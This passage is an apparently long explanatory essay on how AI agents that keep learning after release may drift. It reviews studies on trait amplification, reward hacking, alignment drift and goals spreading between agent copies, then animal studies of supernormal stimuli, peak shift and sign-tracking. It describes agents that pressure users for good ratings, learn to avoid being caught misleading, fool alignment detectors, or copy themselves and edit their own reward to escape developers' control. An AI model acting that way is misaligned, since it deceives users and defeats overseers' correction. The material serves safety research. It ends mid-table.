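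Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the loop continues on chosen outputs alone, the probability of all but the best-liked outputs goes to zero. They also prove that mixing some original data into every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of where it started. In the verbal tic example, the trait levels off at about 6% if a tenth of each round's data comes from the original model, and stays near 1.1% if half does.

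Retraining an agent on its own outputs doesn't make a trait more common unless something favors that trait. Otherwise, the trait's share of the outputs changes only by chance, which often eliminates rare traits. For example, if 1% of an agent's replies have a trait and the next training set contains 100 replies, there is a 37% probability that none of them has it.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave each model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and trained a series of successors, each on text from the one before. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification. When they restarted from the original model in each round and trained it only to imitate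 its predecessor's text, the trait usually persisted or faded. In the free-form document experiments, 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. The exceptions in chat training were sensitive to small changes in the training data. Superstitious optimism grew when 24 examples had introduced it, but with 26 examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round.

However, traits grew reliably, in some runs until they reached an extreme, when training included a preference and the weights carried over from one round to the next. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the chosen one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The chosen replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When the researchers restarted from the original weights each round, growth mostly disappeared, and in the one setup where it occurred,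 it stopped after the second round.

This experiment assumes that users always prefer the newer model's replies, so it can't show how often real users would cause such a loop. It suggests that compounding needs both a steady preference and persistent weights, which an agent that learns in deployment has by design. In several of the strongest cases, the loop also made the text incoherent, and one model ended up producing little but lucky emojis, which a company would surely notice. The judge's coherence scores fell less under preference training, though sentences became much shorter.

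When several models retrain on one another's outputs, human curation for one model also affects the others. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyzes this case. According to the work on co-evolving preferences, it finds that the interaction can amplify, weaken, or reverse the effect of people's choices. A later section describes a loop between models that occurred at OpenAI and spread words for creatures.

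### Too little updating and too much

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the most ambitious proposal for correction through experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their actions, over months or years, instead of from human text. Experts who judge an action before seeing its results can't reward a strategy they fail to appreciate, so Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure consequences, such as exam results for a Spanish tutor, or heart rate, sleep and steps for a fitness assistant. A neural network would select and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. A small amount of user feedback would adjust the network and so steer a large amount of independent learning.

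In this scheme people correct the reward as well as the agent. Silver and Sutton argue that people can often repair a faulty reward function gradually, much as they revise a target after noticing that someone is gaming it. If an agent made too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it did serious damage. They concede that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to build such agents. The company trains with reinforcement learning from scratch and uses no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a post by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors.

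Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but he doesn't agree that user feedback will keep it safe. An agent rewarded for a user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for positive feedback could pressure the user into giving it. Byrnes argues that choosing among many measurements wouldn't help if a powerful agent would do harm while maximizing any combination of them.

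Byrnes also objects that the correction may come too late. An agent that plans ahead evaluates each plan with its learned value estimates, because the reward arrives only after it has acted. For most plans this is harmless, since a bad result lowers the estimate for next time. But if the plan is to copy itself onto outside computers or to edit its own reward function, the developers may no longer be in control next time.

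Byrnes accepts that developers can currently train an agent, watch it, and change the reward when it misbehaves, as Cursor's engineers did. He expects this to work until agents can plan around the intervention, so much of his disagreement with Silver and Sutton concerns systems far more capable than the shop's. Their proposal has a simpler weakness for the shop, because user feedback is good at correcting what users dislike but can't reveal a fault they enjoy. The shop's user feedback is the customer's rating, and customers like apologies.

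*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats the problem as a trade-off in how much to update an agent's "desires", by which Byrnes means roughly its learned value. If the updates stop early, the agent keeps desires that match the intended goal only in the situations it has met, and it may behave badly in new ones, which is called goal misgeneralization. If the updates continue, the desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including its flaws, and the agent starts reward hacking. For example, an agent that stopped learning at release might keep apologizing to people who only want to buy a gift card, while one that never stopped might learn exactly which phrases get five stars.

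Stopping training early may not prevent the error. This standard remedy for overfitting works when a model learns the real pattern in its data before it learns the noise, but Byrnes doubts that an agent learns the intended goal first. He compares "don't mislead people" with "don't get caught misleading people." The second is probably no harder to learn, and he expects the agent to learn it earlier, because people show annoyance when they catch a deception and not when they miss one. If so, even the first updates teach the wrong goal.

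Byrnes thinks selective updating is more promising. He hypothesizes that human compassion depends on the brain learning what others feel mainly while they are present, and pausing that learning when they are absent. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to exploit absent friends, even though nobody would punish them. A designer could similarly block certain updates in certain situations. However, an agent that relies on old desires has to apply them to cases nobody foresaw, and its concept of "human flourishing" may generalize in strange ways. A reader commented on the post that current language models already reason quite well about unfamiliar moral cases, but Byrnes is writing about a different kind of system, and he says he has no solution to the trade-off.

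### Drift through accumulated accidents

So far every error has had a specific cause, such as a feature that shared the credit or a preference among users. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) examine a more general possibility. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned (pursuing what its developers intend) will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if the developers select for alignment throughout, as long as their measures of it are fixed and unreliable.

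The argument begins with an analogy to entropy. A warm pot in a cold room cools because random motion scatters a specific arrangement of energy. A burner can keep the pot warm until the fuel runs out. Alignment is also a specific arrangement, so random changes to weights or memory should tend to disturb it. Developers can counter this with tests and retraining, but any fixed test may become less effective as they keep selecting for systems that pass it, much as a model trained too long against a fixed reward model finds outputs that score well for bad reasons.

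Clymer and colleagues point out a hole in this argument. An agent that developers would fail to catch must be misaligned and also look aligned, which is a specific arrangement too. Something has to explain why drift would favor it. Their candidate is a counting argument, which makes three claims about the space of possible weight settings:

- Hidden misalignment takes up far more of this space than alignment does, among models that perform about equally well.
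- Paths of good performance connect the two regions, so a model can move from one to the other without training pushing it back.
- After many training steps, a model is more likely to be in a larger region, wherever it started.

Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these claims. A model could have many misaligned settings near its current ones and still never reach them, if every route passed through settings that made it worse at its work.

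Their first toy model simulates a population of 10,000 agents that all begin aligned. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and its misalignment would be either detectable or undetectable. At every step, the simulation removes the misaligned agents it can detect and replaces them with aligned ones, drawing their drift probability and detectability from the current population. Undetectable misaligned agents survive and accumulate. But the detectable agents most prone to drift tend to be removed early, so the remaining population drifts more and more slowly.

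Alignment declines roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of steps lowers it by about the same amount. If each doubling lowered alignment by 3 percentage points, it would fall about 30 points over the first 1,000 steps or so and only 3 over the next 1,000. If few agents in the starting population are slow to drift, much more hidden misalignment builds up before the decline levels off.

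The second toy model concerns gradient descent. It has four adjustable numbers: the system's capability, its alignment, and the bias and noisiness of a detector that measures its alignment. Training rewards capability and the detector's reading, which can't exceed 1, and occasionally gives a slight push against alignment. The detector reads, apart from noise,

reading = min(1, alignment + bias).

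In the model, training can change the detector's bias, as it could with a lie detector that reads a network's internal activity. Suppose alignment starts at 1 and bias at 0, and a random push lowers alignment by 0.1. The reading falls to 0.9, and training restores it. Since raising either alignment or bias by a given amount has the same effect on the reading, gradient descent raises both equally, by 0.05 each. The reading is back at 1, but alignment is only 0.95. After ten such pushes and corrections, alignment and bias are both 0.5, and the reading is still 1.

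Noise has a similar effect. A false alarm lowers the reading of an aligned system, and training then makes alarms less likely. Clymer and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a penalty for increasing the bias. Such a penalty may well exist in practice, because changing a network to fool a detector might damage internal features the network needs for its work.

Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment with real models. They trained Llama-3-70B on ordinary instruction-following data that neither rewarded nor punished misalignment, then gave it scenarios that tempted it to break the law to preserve itself. Its behavior changed little, while misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell again. They also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that received no training in honesty or harmlessness but whose written reasoning was mostly benign. Other research they cite provides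 contrary evidence, including a finding that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training.

They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents, and guess that for later ones it will either be wrong or describe a process too slow to matter. So for an agent like the shop's, there is more reason to worry about a consistent push from the reward signal than about accumulated accidents.

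### Goals that change on the job

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, describes three ways an agent's goals could change after release, none of which requires a badly designed reward.

Developers may lose control over what an agent generalizes from when it learns from its daily work. During ordinary training they can remove tasks that teach bad habits and add examples of good conduct, but nobody chooses an agent's daily work to shape its character. The essay cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing, a task that rewards concealment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical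 coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns how to exploit software flaws from legitimate conversations with security researchers. As a partial remedy, Subramani and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of character training to each update, perhaps daily.

An agent could also change its goals by reasoning about them. Richard Ngo calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. Utilitarians, for example, start from common moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. A conflict between goals might start the process. Suppose the shop's agent is supposed to be kind, generous with refunds and quick to apologize, and it decides all three are ways to make customers feel good. Flattery would then serve its new goal, even though the agent was never rewarded for flattery. Subramani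 and colleagues expect agents to reflect on their goals in this way but acknowledge that several other researchers disagree. Such reflection matters more for a learning agent because its conclusions can persist in its weights or notes, whereas an ordinary chatbot would lose them when the conversation ends.

Goals can also spread between copies of an agent, most directly through a shared memory, where one copy's note may change the behavior of every copy that reads it. A long-term goal would spread more readily than a goal like finishing the current chat, because an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to pass it on to other copies, which could then work toward it.

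Redwood Research's May 2026 post *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* treats misalignment spreading during deployment as the most plausible near-term way for a model's copies to become consistently hostile to their developers. It still considers this "quite unlikely right now" because current models are poor at planning and hiding their actions. Its one real example of a trait spreading during use comes from the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The trait spread through public posts.

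If 500 copies of the shop's agent read the same memory, a note in it recommending more apologies could affect all of them by the next morning. Deleting the note would correct all 500, but someone would have to find it first.

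## Animal experiments on exaggerated stimuli

An agent that has learned to value apologies may be more drawn to an apology that is longer and warmer than any in its training. Biologists found similar responses in animals in the 1940s. A supernormal stimulus, as they call it, is an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Some incubating birds, for example, respond more strongly to artificial eggs of certain sizes and colors than to real ones.

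### Gull chicks and the red rod

A herring gull chick gets its parent to regurgitate food by pecking at the parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published experiments in which they showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. A long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed end, though it hardly resembled a gull.

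Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the rod's advantage statistically. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) did, using a closely related species. The chicks hatched in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent. In one experiment, 31 of them saw each model for 30 seconds. They pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, 27% more than the 17.1 pecks they gave a flat card head.

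The same experiment did not support Tinbergen and Perdeck's own explanation. A chick crouching in the nest may first see its parent's bill from below, where the red patch looks long and thin, and they suggested that the rod exaggerates this view. A card model of the bill from below drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the ordinary head.

Exaggerating the bill doesn't increase pecking in every gull species. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman used Tinbergen and Perdeck's method on laughing gull chicks in North Carolina. The chicks pecked at a very long, thin bill 20.7 times a minute and at a normal one 26.8 times. With only nine chicks, the difference could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a supernormal effect.

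### What changed in the retelling

The best-known criticism of Tinbergen's gull work concerns a separate experiment on the color of the patch. Tinbergen left the original data sheets behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford, according to a blog post by Machteld (2013), a former student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate. Ten Cate compared the sheets with Tinbergen's publications and reported in a 2009 essay that Tinbergen's accounts had moved further and further from the data, eventually differing on when and how the experiment took place and what it found.

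In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later blamed the design, because he had shown the red model more often than any other. He adjusted the figures to allow for this, and later described an experiment in which the chicks saw every model equally often, though he had never carried it out.

ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of the original models. When they showed red more often, it again failed to come first. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the others kept their order. Tinbergen's adjusted figures were therefore roughly right, although he had no experiment to support them. The replication also confirmed his reason for adjusting them, since the chicks' interest in the red model fell disproportionately when they saw it more often. Repeated exposure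 made the favored stimulus less attractive, which is the opposite of drift toward it. (The models gave no food, though, and an agent that drifts would usually still be collecting reward.)

Some textbooks still give a simpler version. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* describes the red spot as "necessary" for the chick to peck. But when Ross-Smith removed the spot from a model head, nine lesser black-backed gull chicks pecked it about as often as the complete one.

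Inexperienced chicks peck at a wide range of objects. Ross-Smith also tested chicks from wild nests, which had already spent time with their parents. The heavier chicks, which were probably older, pecked more at a real gull's head and less at a flat card one than lighter chicks did. This suggests that chicks hatch with a loose preference and narrow it as they learn what their parents look like, although the experiment compared chicks of different weights rather than following the same chicks as they grew. Experience seems to have moved the response toward the object that provides food, as continued learning should when the reward signal is right.

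Gull chicks hatched in an incubator peck at the rod without having been fed by anything like it, so their preference comes from evolution. The gull experiments therefore can't show that learned preferences are also stronger for exaggerated stimuli.

### Extrapolating beyond the training range

One way that learning could produce a supernormal response is simple extrapolation. The linear model of how features share credit gave the apology a weight of 0.4, so an apology of the usual strength, 2, added 0.8 to the predicted reward. An apology of strength 4, which never occurred in training, adds twice as much:

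0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

That is more than the reward of 1 for a solved problem with an ordinary apology, so the agent would choose the double-strength apology even without a solution. Because the reward follows a straight line and has no maximum, a stronger apology would earn an even higher reward.

Ross-Smith's results offer some evidence that a chick's response adds up in a similar way. The rod differs from a normal bill in four respects, so Ross-Smith made four model heads, each with one of these features, and showed them to 22 chicks.

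| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over the ordinary head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 | – |
| Thin bill | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Long bill | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Three white stripes | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| Rod with all four features | 20.9 | 10.5 |

The four separate gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's gain of 10.5. A linear model would predict this.

But the features' effects did not simply add up in a second experiment, in which 22 other chicks saw heads with three of the four features. A long, red, striped bill drew 22.3 pecks, about as many as the rod (22.0). The ordinary head drew 20.1, almost twice its earlier score, and the difference between it and the rod was no longer statistically significant. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive models made the chicks peck more overall, and that the response levels off once enough of the features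 are present.

Exaggerating a single feature also increases the response only up to a point. Rods 3 to 4.5 millimeters thick drew the most pecks, about 18.6. The count fell to 13.3 for a 1-millimeter rod and 15.7 for a 12-millimeter one. A linear model would predict the most pecks for either the thinnest or the thickest rod. Extrapolation is therefore a good reason to expect that an agent might favor something more extreme than its training examples, but it doesn't reliably predict how extreme.

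### Peak shift

A learned preference can also overshoot when the response has a definite peak. In 1959 the psychologist Hanson trained pigeons to peck for food at a key lit with a wavelength of 550 nanometers, a yellowish green. Some of the pigeons also learned that pecking earned nothing when the key showed a slightly longer wavelength. Hanson then tested all of them on a range of wavelengths. Pigeons that had seen only the rewarded color pecked most at 550 nanometers. Those that had learned to tell the two colors apart showed what psychologists call peak shift, pecking most at about 540 nanometers, a color that had never earned them food and was farther from the unrewarded one.

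The psychologist Kenneth Spence had already proposed a mechanism that would produce this effect. Reward builds a tendency to respond (excitation) that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Lack of reward builds a tendency not to respond (inhibition) around the unrewarded stimulus. The strength of the animal's response to any stimulus is the excitation minus the inhibition.

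Suppose that both tendencies follow bell-shaped curves with a width (standard deviation) of 1. Excitation has a height of 1 and centers on position 0, and inhibition has a height of 0.5 and centers on position 1. The net response at position x is

e^(−x²/2) − 0.5e^(−(x−1)²/2).

At the peak, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives x = 0.5(x − 1)e^(x−0.5). The solution is about −0.29.

| Position | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
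|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrewarded stimulus) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded stimulus) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| −0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The peak moves because the excitation curve is nearly flat around its top, while the inhibition curve slopes there. Moving from 0 to −0.29 lowers excitation by only 0.04 but lowers inhibition by about 0.09. The shift grows to 0.54 if inhibition is as strong as excitation, and shrinks to 0.11 if the unrewarded stimulus is twice as far away. The response soon drops again beyond the peak, unlike in the linear model.

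The calculation correctly predicts which way the peak shifts but not how high it is. Subtracting inhibition can only lower the response, here from a maximum of 1 to 0.74, but Hanson's pigeons pecked more at their new peak than the other group did at 550 nanometers. Something besides subtraction must therefore have affected their pecking.

If the shop's agent showed peak shift, learning from both five-star ratings for warm replies and one-star ratings for curt ones might lead it to favor a reply warmer than any that had earned five stars. Training on pairs of chosen and rejected replies has a similar structure and could plausibly have the same effect, but the pigeon experiment doesn't establish that it does.

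The effect also depends on how training is done. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) tested bumblebees on artificial flowers in six colors, labeled A to F, ranging from green to blue. In training, flowers of color C held sugar solution and those of color F held only water. The bees then visited flowers of all six colors, none of which held sugar. They chose B, which is on the side of C away from F, about as often as C, although they had never seen B in training. Strang and Muth describe this as a relatively weak peak shift.

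When the researchers left F out of the training, the bees spread their visits more widely and showed no peak shift, which fits Spence's account. The shift also disappeared when they moved the training colors closer together by rewarding D instead of C. If the curves had kept the same width, this should have made the shift larger. Strang and Muth think the harder task narrowed the curves until they barely overlapped, but they didn't measure the inhibition curve directly. A drop of stronger sugar solution shortly before the test also seemed to weaken the shift, though the fall in visits to B narrowly missed statistical significance.

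Color may be a poor model for apologies, because apologies can become stronger. Strang and Muth note that when stimuli differ in intensity, as brighter and dimmer lights do, animals may keep responding more to the stronger one. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, call a preference open-ended if it doesn't decline anywhere in the range considered. A wider range might still reveal a peak. If an agent prefers the strongest apology a developer tests, the developer knows only that any peak is at or beyond that strength.

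### When people learn a rule

People often show no peak in such experiments. If they notice that one category is darker than the other, they can apply that rule most confidently to the darkest and lightest examples, even when these look little like the training examples. Their accuracy then keeps rising toward both ends of the range.

*Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) tested what happens when people have a rule but can't always use it. Students learned which of two artists had made each picture of nine colored circles. One artist's circles were slightly bluer and the other's slightly greener, and they also differed in size. The researchers told each student whether to attend to color or size. In the test, one group could use the resulting rule on every picture, while the other could use it on only half, because the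 rest differed only in the feature they hadn't been told to attend to.

In the first group, accuracy rose steadily toward the extremes. In the second, it was highest for pictures slightly more extreme than the training examples, and then fell, as in peak shift. The fall just missed the threshold for significance, so the evidence for it is weak. Accuracy in the second group kept rising toward the extremes if the rule had applied to the previous picture, and peaked at less extreme pictures if it hadn't. Lee and Livesey conclude that people learn both the rule and what the examples look like, and return to judging by resemblance when the rule becomes hard to use.

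Language models can also state and follow rules, so they may not extrapolate as a pigeon does. An agent that had learned "the warmer the apology, the better the rating" might make its apologies much warmer than one that compared each reply with those that had scored well. The rule might come from its own notes or from its reasoning about past chats.

Lee and Livesey describe an earlier experiment in which Livesey and McLaren trained people to distinguish two shades of green. Those who hadn't noticed the difference during training showed peak shift early in the test, then gradually came to do best on the most extreme shades, presumably because they had worked out the rule. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to drift, but it took place within a single session, and the participants were sorting colors into categories, not choosing what they liked. No experiment here followed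 a preference over a long period in which the subject kept acting on it and earning rewards. The experiments on pigeons, bees and students show that learning can put the strongest response outside the range of the training examples, but they don't show whether that response then keeps moving.

### Preferences that nothing selected for

Biologists use "receiver bias" to mean any built-in or learned skew in how an animal responds to signals. In the 1990s Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used small simulated neural networks to study where such biases come from, and Enquist continued this work with Stefano Ghirlanda. In these models, a network receives a pattern and responds more or less strongly. Selection favors networks that respond to the right signal and ignore the wrong ones, but it can act only on responses to patterns the networks receive. A grid of 36 squares, each black or white, can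 show about 69 billion patterns, and a network might receive only a handful of them. Its responses to all the others are by-products, and some may be stronger than its response to the signal it evolved to recognize.

Such a preference stays hidden until the right pattern appears. If the sender of the signal can also change, a variant that happens to excite the network more will spread, and the signal becomes exaggerated even though the exaggeration carries no useful information. Lindsay and colleagues argue that a receiver bias is enough to start and drive this process without the receiver changing, and may therefore be the right default explanation for extravagant ornaments.

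Ghirlanda and Enquist have argued that supernormal responses and peak shift are essentially the same phenomenon, and that evolution produces supernormal responses in the same way that training produces peak shift. Other biologists place the two phenomena on a continuum because they depend on experience to different degrees.

One objection to the by-product account is that selection may have shaped the preference for some other purpose. Several species of fish prefer red mates even where the males are not red, perhaps because red indicates nutritious food. Ross-Smith proposes a similar explanation for the gulls' preference for the rod, since worms and small fish can be long, reddish and striped. In feeding tests, chicks chose food that shared the rod's stripes, color and thinness, which gives the idea some support but doesn't rule out a by-product. The simulated networks show that hidden preferences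 can arise without being selected for, but they are far simpler than a nervous system and can't be used to determine how any particular animal got such a preference.

Ross-Smith notes that a bill that provoked too much pecking could waste a chick's energy and distract it from the food. If animals keep meeting a signal that harms them in this way, selection can weaken their response to it. A reward model also receives signals, and the agent that trains against it sends them. But the reward model's bias doesn't weaken in this way unless the developers retrain it.

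## Animal and human experiments on reward cues and habits

Gull chicks peck at a red rod without any training. A rat can learn to treat a metal lever in a similar way, sniffing and biting it as though it were food, if food regularly arrives just after the lever appears. The lever means nothing to the rat at first, so its appeal must come from the reward. An apology would gain its appeal to the shop's support agent in the same way. Animals can also keep repeating an action after they have stopped wanting its result, which psychologists usually attribute to habit. Habit and attraction to a cue can produce similar behavior.

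### Rats that go to the lever

In the standard procedure, a lever slides into the rat's chamber for eight seconds. After it slides out, a food pellet drops into a nearby cup. The rat gets the pellet whether or not it touches the lever. Some rats, which psychologists call sign-trackers, go to the lever anyway and press, sniff or gnaw it. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the cup and wait.

Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, pooled results from 1,878 rats. They scored each rat from −1 (it went only to the cup) to +1 (it went only to the lever), based on how often, how reliably and how quickly it approached each. With cutoffs at −0.5 and 0.5, 35% of the rats were sign-trackers, 30% were goal-trackers, and 35% did some of both. Meyer and colleagues call the cutoffs somewhat arbitrary. The proportions also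 vary between suppliers and between batches from the same supplier.

The goal-trackers learned that the lever predicted food just as well as the sign-trackers did. They checked the food cup much more often while the lever was out than at other times, and they learned to do this about as quickly as the sign-trackers learned to approach the lever. So a rat can know that a cue predicts food without being drawn to the cue.

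Sign-trackers will also work for the lever. In a later test, rats could make the lever appear by poking their noses into a hole, although no food followed. Rats with higher scores poked more, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.64 in two datasets. This is stronger evidence than the gnawing because the rats had to learn a new action whose only result was the lever. Researchers use the term "incentive salience" for the property that makes a cue attractive and worth working for.

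### Two accounts of dopamine

Temporal-difference learning is one explanation of how a cue comes to attract an animal. Early in training, dopamine-releasing cells fire when food arrives. As the animal learns, they fire at the cue instead, and the prediction error in the learning rule shifts in the same way. On this account, dopamine signals prediction errors, and the cue's value is a prediction of the food.

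Flagel and colleagues (2011) found that the dopamine burst moved from the food to the lever in rats that were sign-trackers but stayed with the food in goal-trackers, as described in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026). If dopamine signaled only prediction errors, the burst should have moved in both groups, since both had learned that the lever meant food.

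The rival account holds that dopamine makes animals want a cue. Heck and colleagues favor it, partly because artificially increasing dopamine can make animals pursue a cue they had strongly avoided, with no new learning. A forecast of reward would have to change through experience. Some researchers combine the two accounts, proposing that sign-trackers rely mainly on a system in which dopamine prediction errors attach value directly to cues, while goal-trackers rely on one that learns which event follows which.

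Flagel and colleagues also concluded that rats need dopamine to learn sign-tracking but not goal-tracking. Roughley and Killcross (2019) found otherwise in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*. They trained some rats with a lever and others with a clicking sound, which gives rats nothing to approach, so they go to the food cup. Some of the rats received a dopamine-blocking drug before each of the first seven sessions, then had five sessions without it. If the drug had only prevented the rats from acting on what they had learned, they should have responded normally as soon as it was stopped.

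In their first session without the drug, the rats trained with clicks seemed to recover at once, while those trained with the lever did not. But the drug had also made the click-trained rats check the cup less between clicks. After Roughley and Killcross subtracted this background rate, these rats showed a learning deficit in that session too. Drugs that blocked one family of dopamine receptors impaired both kinds of learning, while drugs that blocked another family impaired only sign-tracking. This suggests that dopamine may both signal errors and make cues wanted. However, over 95% of rats of this strain become sign-trackers when the cue is a lever, so the results may not show how natural goal-trackers learn.

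The dispute matters for artificial agents because ordinary temporal-difference learning includes only the forecast. As the earlier example of a cue worth 0.89 showed, an agent can value a cue highly and still have no reason to linger at it. Wanting would require an additional mechanism, which rats seem to have. Heck and colleagues report that rats respond more strongly to a cue that is sometimes followed by food than to one that always is, and that the effect can last after the reward becomes reliable. One explanation is that animals explore uncertain cues to learn more about them. A temporal-difference learner would value a cue half as much if food followed it half the time instead of always. Noisy customer ratings therefore wouldn't by themselves make apologies more attractive to an agent that used only the standard rule.

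### When the food makes the rat ill

A rat that cares about the lever only as a sign of food should lose interest in it once the food becomes disgusting. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola tested this on 48 rats in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015), using drops of sugar solution as the reward. After 7 or 15 training sessions, half of the rats drank the solution in their home cages and then received an injection that made them ill. The other half received the solution and the injection on different days, so they had no reason to connect the solution with the illness.

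All the rats then returned to the chamber, where the lever came and went as before but no sugar followed. This kept them from learning anything new about the lever and the sugar during the test. The rats that had come to dislike sugar pressed the lever more than they had in training and tended to visit the cup less. The other rats showed no significant change in either behavior. A drinking test afterward confirmed the aversion: many of the rats that had come to dislike sugar drank nothing in 20 minutes.

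Almost all of the change came from rats that had favored the cup. Morrison and colleagues split the rats at the median score, which left 12 lever-favoring and 12 cup-favoring rats in each group. In the lever-favoring rats, the aversion did not significantly change either behavior. Rats that had favored the cup more strongly in training shifted their behavior more.

Few of these rats were sign-trackers by the usual standard. The median score was −0.466, so the "sign-tracker" half included many rats that Meyer and colleagues would have classed as intermediate. With 12 rats in each group, the comparison could also miss a moderate effect. The lever-favoring rats kept visiting the cup after they had learned to dislike the sugar, perhaps because the cup had become attractive in the same way as the lever. If so, observing where a rat goes isn't enough to determine why it goes there.

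Other experiments have found that devaluation reduces sign-tracking. In *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation*, González, Garre-Frutos and colleagues (2025) cite Derman and colleagues, who found this effect and explain sign-tracking by what the rats expect to receive. Morrison and colleagues discuss an older experiment by Cleland and Davey, in which rats pressed less once the reward lost its value. That experiment used two levers and two rewards, and reversed the arrangement several times, which may have given the rats more reason to keep track of what each lever brought. Resistance to devaluation therefore probably depends on the procedure as well as the rat.

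### How close this comes to value transfer

Sign-tracking is the closest biological parallel to value transfer. The food is delivered the same way throughout, but the animal's response to a cue that accompanies it changes. The cue, a lever, never produces food, but some rats come to work for the lever itself and may keep approaching it after the food has lost its value.

A preference in the sense used for the shop's agent also requires giving up reward, and the standard procedure can't test this because the food arrives whatever the animal does. González and colleagues cite a review by Colaizzi and colleagues reporting that sign-tracking can persist even when it makes the animal lose its reward. González and colleagues also used a task in which people lost points by looking at a reward cue. People had to find a diamond among circles and report whether the line inside it was horizontal or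 vertical, earning 0.1 points for every millisecond by which they beat a one-second limit. Sometimes one of the circles was colored, and one color meant that the trial was worth ten times as many points. Glancing at that circle slowed people down, and a delay of 20 milliseconds on such a trial would lose them 20 points. In tasks of this kind, people still tend to respond more slowly when the high-value color appears. They presumably don't choose to look, so this is at most a preference in a very limited sense.

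The timing fits drift less well. Rats separate into types within about five days of training, and Meyer and colleagues report that the types stayed distinct and stable in rats trained for up to 22 days, with no gradual shift from goal-tracking to sign-tracking. If the shop's agent resembled these rats, its attraction to apologies would probably appear early in training and then level off. If that training took place before release, the attraction would be a late-revealed error.

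### Overtraining in rats

Habits are thought to develop more slowly, through repetition. In the early 1980s, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then devalued the pellets by making the rats ill after they had eaten some. After moderate training, rats pressed less for the devalued food, as expected if they were pressing to get it, but after extensive training they kept pressing (summarized in de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). The usual explanation is that repetition builds a direct link from the situation to the action, and this link doesn't depend on the outcome.

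These experiments are the main source of the idea that more repetition means more habit, but even in rats the evidence is mixed. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) points to recent findings that conflict with this idea. De Wit and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats that could choose between two actions during training stayed sensitive to the outcome even after extensive training. Rats also become less sensitive to devaluation when a reward becomes available after some interval of time than when it depends on the number of presses. A support agent has many possible replies in every chat, so it is more like the rats that had a choice.

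### Five failures in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues seemed to find the same effect in people. Their 31 participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips, for either one day or three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterward, while those with three days kept pressing.

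De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits in five experiments with 304 people in total.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
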